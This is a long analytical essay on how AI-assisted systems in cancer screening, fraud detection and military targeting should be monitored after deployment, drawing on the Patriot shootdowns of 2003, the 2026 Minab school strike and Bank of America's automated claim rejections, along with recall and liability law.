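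Agreement between readers and the AI is harder to interpret. At one of the trusts that Luis and colleagues studied, readers accepted the AI's output more often as the sessions went on. They may have learned when to trust it, or stopped checking it. A hospital can tell the difference only if it knows which answers were right, so some of the readings it uses for monitoring should come from radiologists who haven't seen the software's marks.

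If software closes normal cases by itself, there is no human report to compare with its result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. The idea is sound, but it would find few missed cancers in lung screening. In the scan example, there are 27 missed cancers among 9,036 unflagged people, so a random audit of 500 would include one or two, and the radiologist might miss those as well.

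The hospital can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests borrowing methods that choose the cases a model is most uncertain about. Suppose radiologists reread half of the 1,000 unflagged scans with the highest scores and one in 20 of the rest, about 900 scans in total. Each cancer found in the first group counts as two, and each in the second counts as 20. If they find ten in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 20 missed cancers. One cancer in the second group would double it to 40, so the estimate is still rough. But leaving out the second group would be worse, because the audits would then never catch a program that had started giving low scores to some kind of tumour.

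A bank can audit unflagged payments at almost no cost, since cardholders report many of the frauds among them. It can't easily tell which of the payments it declines were genuine. It is therefore worth continuing after launch the random approvals that a bank can use beforehand to estimate false declines. Suppose 14% of declined payments are normally fraudulent. If the share falls to 7%, the number of genuine payments refused for every fraud stopped rises from about six to about 13. By the same formula as before, about 126 random approvals are enough to detect this change. At $20 each, they would lose the bank about $350 to fraud at the normal rate. The bank shouldn't randomly approve large payments or payments on cards it knows to be stolen, so it would learn little about false declines of expensive purchases.

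### Comparing versions and hospitals

Software updates are the easiest changes to check, because a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same scans and compare the results the same day. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a program that measures lung nodules. When both versions analysed the same scans, their nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about a fifth of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the recommended follow-up.

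Carey reports a similar comparison in *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*. Researchers at a Cleveland hospital ran 110 lung-screening scans through two versions of a program that scores calcium in the heart's arteries. The new version gave systematically lower scores, which moved some patients into different risk categories. Radiologists mostly preferred the old version, and the hospital is not relying on the new one, according to AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. Their preference doesn't prove that the old scores were right, but installing the update without checking it might have changed patients' treatment for no medical reason.

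Comparing hospitals can reveal local faults. If a program flags 10% of scans across a network but 14% at one hospital that does 2,000 scans a year, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital may have sicker patients or a badly adjusted scanner, and someone has to find out which. A fault in a new version would affect every hospital at once, so this comparison wouldn't reveal it. Makers could address this by releasing each update to half of the hospitals first.

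### Why complaints aren't enough

Many regulators and hospitals rely on staff to report problems. This works best when the failure is obvious and someone connects it to the device. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed has no reason to file a report at the time. When the cancer appears a year later, a doctor would have to go back to the old scan, check the software's output and recognise the miss as a device problem.

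Reports also don't show how many cases a system has handled, so ten reports could mean ten errors in 1,000 scans or in a million. A hospital that encourages reporting will look worse than one that doesn't. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that relying on such reports is likely to be insufficient because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

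The US patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) expanded its voluntary reporting network in August to cover AI errors and near misses. It noted that no central body tracks how often healthcare AI is wrong. ECRI had surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% weren't sure. The tools were often note-taking programs and chatbots, so we can learn little from the survey about cancer detection. But if a third of respondents aren't sure whether they have seen an error, a low number of reports is weak evidence that a program is safe.

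Few makers seem to plan anything more active. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-authorised healthcare AI products had plans for surveillance after launch.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to evaluate AI medical devices in real-world use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI Enabled Medical* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked which measurements hospitals use, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was not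 guidance, and no general monitoring requirement appears to have followed from it.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper sets no policy. This approach could make sense for a device whose errors show up within days, but it would be a bad choice for one that looks for cancer, because one centre could take more than three years to notice a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

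The second, more practical step is an FDA contract, announced by ECRI (2026) on 3 December, to build a public surveillance system for AI devices using 12 months of performance data from a group of US hospitals. Pooling hospitals' data is the right way to address the shortage of cases. But ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and 12 months of data will miss many cancers that take longer to surface.

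### Finding out what a strike hit

After a strike, military analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. They compare images from before and after, judge whether the weapon hit the intended spot, and estimate whether the target can still function. These judgments, like combat results in general, provide more evidence about the weapon than about the choice of target.

Civilian-harm tracking starts with reports of people who may have been hurt. A tracking team collects these reports from soldiers, relatives, hospitals, journalists and aid groups, matches each one to a strike by time and place, and decides whether it is credible. NATO forces in Afghanistan set up such a team in 2008. In the US military, civilian-protection staff do much of this work, and the Pentagon cut their numbers before the Minab strike.

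A military can badly misjudge its own strike without outside help, as happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021. American commanders believed a drone had destroyed a car carrying a bomb, and the most senior US officer publicly called the strike "righteous". Reporters visited the site, spoke to the driver's relatives and colleagues, and traced the car's movements that day on security cameras. The Pentagon admitted 19 days after the strike that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose this target, but if software had wrongly nominated it, the mistake would have been just as hard to recognise from the air.

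Comparisons over whole campaigns suggest that armies miss most of the civilian harm they cause. For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the strikes by the US-led coalition had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figure for Iraq was about one in 157. Across Iraq and Syria, the coalition has acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars puts the minimum at about 8,000.

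The outside figures have weaknesses too. Khan and Gopal worked in populated areas near the fighting, where strikes were probably more dangerous to civilians than elsewhere in Iraq. Airwars relies heavily on local news and social media, which may attribute deaths to the coalition that another force caused. The military has video and intelligence that outsiders never see. But the coalition dismissed many reports because it found no strike in its logs at that place and time, so if the logs were incomplete, it could have labelled real deaths "non-credible". Site visits don't depend on those logs, and a 31-fold gap is hard to explain by the choice of area alone.

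An army could settle much of this by investigating a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone has complained. If one strike in five kills civilians, investigators who visit 20 random sites have a 99% chance of finding at least one such strike. If the rate is one in 157, the chance is only 12%. Investigators can't safely reach every site during a war, but they could interview witnesses by phone, buy commercial satellite images and visit once the fighting has moved on.

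Comparing two incomplete lists can also help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose the military confirms 40 incidents of civilian harm, outside investigators confirm 100, and 25 are on both lists. The military has found a quarter of the incidents the investigators confirmed. If it has also found a quarter of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.25, or 160, of which 45 are on neither list. This assumes the two lists are independent. In practice, both are more likely to include large, well-publicised strikes, so the true total is probably higher.

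These methods can show whether the targeting software has become worse only if each strike record includes the software's version, score and source data, and the approving officer's decision. Even with good records, an army would have to investigate about 790 strikes to detect, with the same error rates as in the cancer example, that wrong nominations among approved strikes had doubled from 1% to 2%. It therefore can't wait for a statistical trend, and a single confirmed strike on a misidentified school should trigger a review of every similar nomination.

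## How did safeguards fail in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly fighter jets. In February 2026, US Tomahawk missiles apparently hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. People decided to fire on at least one of the jets, and probably on the school, but they relied on wrong labels. The checks that should have exposed the errors were missing, were skipped, or ran without stopping the attack.

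### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery combines a radar, software that classifies the objects the radar detects, and missiles that can destroy aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. They also shot down one British and one American jet, killing three aircrew, and mistakenly tracked another American jet, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

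The British loss is the better documented of the two. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a Patriot destroyed the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so the operators believed they were defending themselves.

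Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers automatically. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working normally. When the jet began its descent, its flight path also matched the software's criteria for these missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

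Three minutes passed between the classification and the jet's destruction. That might have been long enough to check with another unit, but vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", which seems to mean without its normal links to other units. Newly trained operators, not the software, fired the missile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame.

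| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply from the jet | Ineffective | The equipment had probably failed without the crew noticing |
| Criteria for recognising missiles | Ineffective | They were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land |
| Full communications with other units | Absent | Vital equipment had not arrived |
| Operators' decision to fire | Ineffective | New operators accepted the software's label |
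| Repair of a known weakness | Absent | Identification problems had never had a robust fix |

Nobody seems to have bypassed anything, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have saved the Tornado's crew.

In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the task force wrote in its summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the military's inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The task force wrote that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it properly (Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

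The operators decided to fire on the Tornado, but they had little information besides the software's label. Giving them a greater role would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

### Why a rule-based system is still relevant

Patriot classified objects using criteria that engineers had written, rather than a trained model. Those criteria were meant for missiles worldwide, but the software applied them in a war where many friendly aircraft were flying. A trained model would have the same problem if its developers trained it on missiles from around the world but on too few jets coming in to land.

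The low base rate of enemy missiles could also make many alarms false with either kind of software. As an invented example, suppose friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights past Patriot batteries, the IFF equipment fails on one flight in 500, and half of those aircraft match the missile criteria at some point. The software would then label ten friendly aircraft as missiles. If the enemy fired ten real anti-radiation missiles, half of the alarms would be false, and if it fired none, all of them would be.

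Written rules do have the advantage that people can read them. An officer could have compared Patriot's criteria with a list of Iraqi weapons before the war. With a learned model, testers would have to find the same fault by experiment, for example by flying friendly aircraft past the battery with their IFF equipment switched off.

### What would have saved the Tornado?

The most promising requirement is a second source of information. A battery near a friendly air base should not fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile until someone outside the battery has confirmed that no friendly aircraft is there. If the battery has no working link to anyone outside, it should hold fire. This rule would work whether the original mistake came from failed IFF equipment, overly broad criteria or something nobody had thought of.

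The rule carries a risk, because a real anti-radiation missile could destroy the radar and kill its operators. The Army could limit that risk by exempting ballistic missiles, the main threat that Patriot stopped in 2003. Operators could also switch off the radar while they checked, which might make an anti-radiation missile miss but would leave the base temporarily undefended.

Narrower criteria would have been cheaper, but they would have helped only if the Tornado's flight path fell outside them. A better alarm for IFF failures could have warned the Tornado's crew, but it would not have warned a crew whose IFF equipment worked if the battery did not receive its reply.

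### What is established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 deaths. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll.

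Satellite images available to outsiders show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base for years before the strike. The two shared a compound in 2013. By about 2017, walls divided them and each had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings at the school.

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. The US is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find 'reasonable grounds' to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. As of June, Airwars had found no official US admission of civilian harm, but the US had said the attack "correlated" with its own strikes on the base.

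### What anonymous officials say went wrong

Most public knowledge of the targeting process comes from unnamed officials who told Bloomberg and CNN about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry or the events behind it. Their accounts agree on many points, but outsiders can't check them against the documents.

The officials told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the military reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main entry.

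According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that the people preparing the target had used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 should have shown the walls and the soccer pitch, which were already visible in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed. If nobody recognised it, a newer picture would have helped only if someone had checked it for signs of civilian use.

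The database contained alerts about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to CNN's sources. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The alerts were requests to verify the old intelligence again, and were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

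The rush came from the plan for the war's first day, when the US hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff put the school and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders plan operations. Officials said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day, but Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear whether Maven's software or the people using it made the recommendation.

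Some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting problems in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

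Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error, but none reviewed the site. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that these specialists help commanders confirm that targets are military and compile "no strike" lists that include schools. Hegseth had cut their numbers across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory.

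| Safeguard | Status | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the main database | Ineffective | Images show the site had changed; officials describe the old entry |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Ineffective | Anonymous officials |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Bypassed | CNN's anonymous sources |
| A check in Maven for stale data | Absent, though some staff expected one | Anonymous officials; Palantir says this was not its job |
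| Civilian-harm review | Absent | Anonymous officials |
| Human approval | Ineffective | General statements that people make the final decision |

The last row is less certain than it looks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people keep final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). But the Pentagon has not published what the approving officer saw or how long the officer spent on it.

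### The inquiry and the UN's conclusion

The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general outside the chain of command of those involved, according to Lawfare. Central Command received the findings in April and has held them since. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years.

After a major strike, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but they had not done so for Minab by early July. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the review, while a US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

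In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No public version appears to have followed. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still calls the inquiry ongoing, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. The 30 days might therefore never begin, so a fixed date would work better.

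In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The mission said that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly (The Times of Israel's *UN mission*). It pointed to murals, school signs and playgrounds that were publicly visible before the attack. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by missiles meant for the base next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

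The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report and said its own investigation was continuing. The White House said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department dismissed the findings as not credible. None of the three addressed the evidence about the building.

The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The evidence that the US should have known about the school is much stronger than the evidence that commanders knew they were taking a serious risk. The murals and playgrounds show only that a careful analyst could have identified the school. The bypassed alerts are better evidence of recklessness because, if CNN's sources are right, commanders knew their information was unreliable. But the reported alerts warned that intelligence was old,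 not that this building was a school.

### Too much AI, or too little checking?

At first, officials mostly blamed people for the Minab strike. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that Semafor's sources also blamed human failures. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were naming overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

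These accounts can both be true. The wrong database entry existed before anyone put the school into Maven, and a planner with a paper list could have started from the same entry. But a slower process would have produced fewer targets and given people more time to question each one. Some staff also seem to have relied on a check that did not exist and taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is worse than knowing that there is no check. This differs from the automation-bias experiments, in which radiologists followed wrong answers.

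The opposite reading is that the military had too little automation. Software that connected the two databases could have shown planners the analyst's note, and a comparison with public maps might have flagged the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the replacement for the old database was behind schedule. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how useful they are without knowing how many errors they missed and how many false warnings they raised.

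The alerts weaken this reading, because the military already had an automatic check for old intelligence and commanders chose to ignore it, so more warnings would not have helped. Too little automated checking is probably the better explanation for how the school got onto the list, and haste and misplaced trust in Maven are the better explanation for why nobody took it off. Neither side's account is disinterested, since Pentagon officials may prefer to blame software and Palantir has a clear commercial interest in blaming the data.

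### What would have stopped the Minab strike?

The alert about old intelligence should have been a block. Before a building or other fixed site can go to an officer for approval, an analyst should have to examine a recent image, say from the last 30 days, and record in the main database what is there now. Only someone outside the command planning the attack should be able to waive this requirement, and only for a named target.

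A fresh look at the site would very probably have caught the error, because the walls, murals and playground were visible from above or in public sources. The analyst would have to look for evidence of civilian use, not just confirm that the building was still standing. The analyst would also have to record the result, because people had apparently noticed changes at the site before without correcting the entry.

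These checks would have been manageable even at the pace of that first day. If each took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 analysts. The military would have had to postpone or cancel strikes on some targets because no recent image was available. Moving targets such as missile launchers would need a different rule.

It is less clear that the alternatives would have prevented the strike. Connecting the databases would have revealed the analyst's note, but the note reportedly described modifications to the site, which a hurried planner might have taken for changes to a military base. Bloomberg's sources weren't sure that a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. A check by Maven would have helped only if the software had better information than the entry it was checking.

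Requiring analysts to re-examine targets would still miss some errors. If ten targets on a hypothetical list of 1,000 were civilian buildings and analysts recognised nine, one would remain on the list. A civilian-harm review would then be most useful for buildings that look military from above, because reviewers can ask who is inside.

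## What happens after a failure, and who is answerable?

A hospital, bank or army that finds a serious fault should stop or restrict the system, find everyone the fault affected, correct what it can, investigate, change the system, and test it again before restarting. It should save the faulty version and its records before changing anything, or it may never work out which cases went wrong.

| | Lung screening | Card payments | Targeting |
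|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict | Radiologists read unaided, at least for the affected kind of scan | The bank returns to its old model, or asks for codes instead of declining | Commanders withdraw pending targets that share the fault |
| Find those affected | Every scan the faulty version read | Every payment, account or claim it blocked | Every strike that relied on the same version or data |
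| Correct | Reread scans and call patients back | Restore access, refund money and cover late fees | Treat the wounded and compensate families |
| Retest | The missed cancers, plus new scans | The wrongly blocked payments, plus recent ones | The misidentified sites, plus unfamiliar ones |

The retest needs new cases because developers can easily make a system handle one known tumour or school correctly without fixing the kind of error behind the failure. Investigators also have to share their findings with the people still using similar systems, which reportedly didn't happen after Minab.

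### Finding the patients a program missed

In a device recall, the maker corrects or withdraws a product. For software, this often means only an update, which protects future patients. The update does not help patients whose scans the old version misread, so the hospital has to find them itself.

Suppose the software read the first section's 10,000 scans before any radiologist did and closed 9,036 of them, including 27 with cancer. Rereading the closed scans would take about 330 hours at 133 seconds each, the unaided reading time in the American reader study. If radiologists found 16 of the 27 cancers, that would be about 20 hours of work per cancer, which seems well worth it. If the fault affected only thick slices and a tenth of the scans had them, rereading would take about 33 hours. The hospital can narrow the search this way only if it recorded the software version and slice thickness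 for every scan.

Recalls of AI medical devices are fairly rare but tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

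Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of maker, the clearance date and the medical specialty. That fits the case for testing before launch but doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest pressure from investors for faster launches as a reason. Another possible reason is that large companies have more users to find faults and more staff to handle complaints. The study leaves out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so it misses some corrected faults.

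### When jurors know that the software saw it

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Causation can be hard to prove for a missed cancer, because the tumour might have been just as deadly if the radiologist had found it. The software's output now also affects how people judge whether the doctor breached the duty.

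Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Jurors were harsher on the radiologist if AI had detected it, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". If both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third when the researchers also told them how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

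Jurors' blame also depended on how the radiologist used the software. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with a similar brain-bleed case, in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Nearly 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. Only 53% blamed one who had read it both before and after the alert, although the patient suffered the same injury. This gives radiologists a legal reason to read the scan before seeing the AI's alert, even though the medical evidence for doing so is weaker.

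The effect isn't limited to radiologists or to American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to imagine judging a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The 1,202 American adults rated the decision's reasonableness from 1 to 7:

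| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the doctor's rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor's choice. In Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, 248 physicians also rated a doctor lower for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.31 against 6.03). Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, but the same results suggest that the law may discourage them from overruling it.

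A radiologist risks a lawsuit for wrongly dismissing a mark, but rarely for ordering a needless scan. The 5% follow-up threshold discussed earlier implied that a missed cancer was 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. If fear of being sued makes a radiologist treat a missed cancer as 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and many more healthy people get follow-up scans.

These were short written cases, and real jurors would hear days of expert testimony. Still, it seems fair to tell jurors how often the software raises false alarms. In the first section's example, more than 90% of its alarms were wrong, so dismissing one was usually right.

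### Suing the maker in Europe

American patients can also sue the software's maker, and 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block such claims. The maker can argue that the doctor made the final decision, but that defense will soon be much weaker in the EU.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A patient who makes a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient can instead show that a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The manufacturer can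 try to rebut these presumptions.

Several other provisions suit cancer software well:

- A radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.
- A maker that controls updates can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale, if the cause was an update or the lack of a necessary safety update.
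- Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Patients have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.

A missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect. If a program has a labelled sensitivity of 90%, patients should expect it to miss one cancer in ten, so a patient would probably have to show that it did worse than promised or failed on a kind of tumour it was sold to detect. One hospital may take years to gather that evidence, so the right to disclosure could matter more than the presumptions. A breach of mandatory safety rules would also create a presumption of defect. But the AI Act's duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, and until then patients will have to rely mainly on device law.

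Makers still have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, though countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence should be weak when a learned model fails on a new scanner and testing the model on that scanner would have exposed the problem, though the maker might argue that nobody could have predicted how it would fail.

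The new liability rules will start unevenly across the EU. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its national law by June. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). These delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

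The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Claims against hospitals and doctors therefore still depend on national law. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Law Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

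### Stolen money comes back, refused payments don't

Cardholders have much simpler rights when a thief uses their card. US law limits a credit-card customer's loss to $50. For debit cards, the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Consumer liability* sets the same limit if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and $500 after that. A customer who leaves a fraud on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If it rejects a claim without a reasonable basis, the customer can receive triple damages, according to the statute's section on errors, also on govinfo.

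The cardholder's bank and the shop's side then divide the loss under the card network's rules. The cardholder's bank usually bears it for chip payments in shops, and the shop often bears it for online payments without authentication. Either way, the loss mostly falls on businesses that can help prevent fraud.

The planned EU Payment Services Regulation would still require banks to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day. But according to Freshfields, a bank with objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud could delay the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. A false alarm could leave an honest customer without the money for three weeks. Banks would also have to fully refund customers who were tricked into paying by a fraudster posing as their bank, provided the customers told the bank and the police. According to The Paypers, this right doesn't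 cover romance or investment scams.

The remedies for a false decline are far weaker. Under the US debit-card statute, a bank is liable for damage caused by failing to make a payment that its account terms required. If the failure was an honest error and the bank had reasonable procedures, the customer can recover only the losses they can prove. A shopper who paid with another card has little loss to prove, and account terms often let the bank refuse suspicious payments.

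American credit-card customers may not learn why a payment failed. Lenders normally have to explain an "adverse action", such as rejecting a loan application. *Comment for 1002.2*, an official interpretation from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, excludes refusals at the point of sale when the circumstances suggest fraud. EU law is a little better, since it generally requires the bank to notify the customer of a refusal, with reasons if possible and a way to correct factual mistakes. Banks could tell a customer who has confirmed their identity that a fraud check caused the refusal, without giving detailed reasons, which they can fairly say would help thieves.

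The new product liability directive won't help either, because it covers injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss.

### How Bank of America rejected 188,000 claims

The best-documented case of a fraud system wrongly blocking many people involved cards that carried unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The system judged customers' claims of theft rather than their purchases, and it used simple automatic rules and, as far as anyone has reported, no machine learning. But the case shows how a bank can wrongly block people when nobody checks its automatic fraud flags.

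According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022), bank staff used to investigate such claims by comparing locations, checking cash-machine footage or contacting the customer. On 28 September 2020, after a surge in claims, the bank switched to a filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank automatically rejected it and usually froze the card. It wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims this way. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already paid, and took the money back.

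Some customers lost access to their benefits for months, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. Californians generally had to verify their identity through a state agency that was resolving only 1% of its calls in August 2020. Until March 2021, the main exceptions were people whose complaints reached the bank's executives through politicians, lawyers or the media.

For more than eight months, the bank kept rejecting claims on the filter's result alone. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it had already acknowledged that judging fraud properly would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at the existing volume. Because the bank could not review the flags, it had reason not to freeze people's money based on them. It could have withheld refunds of disputed amounts until it had investigated, while leaving customers access to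 the rest of their money.

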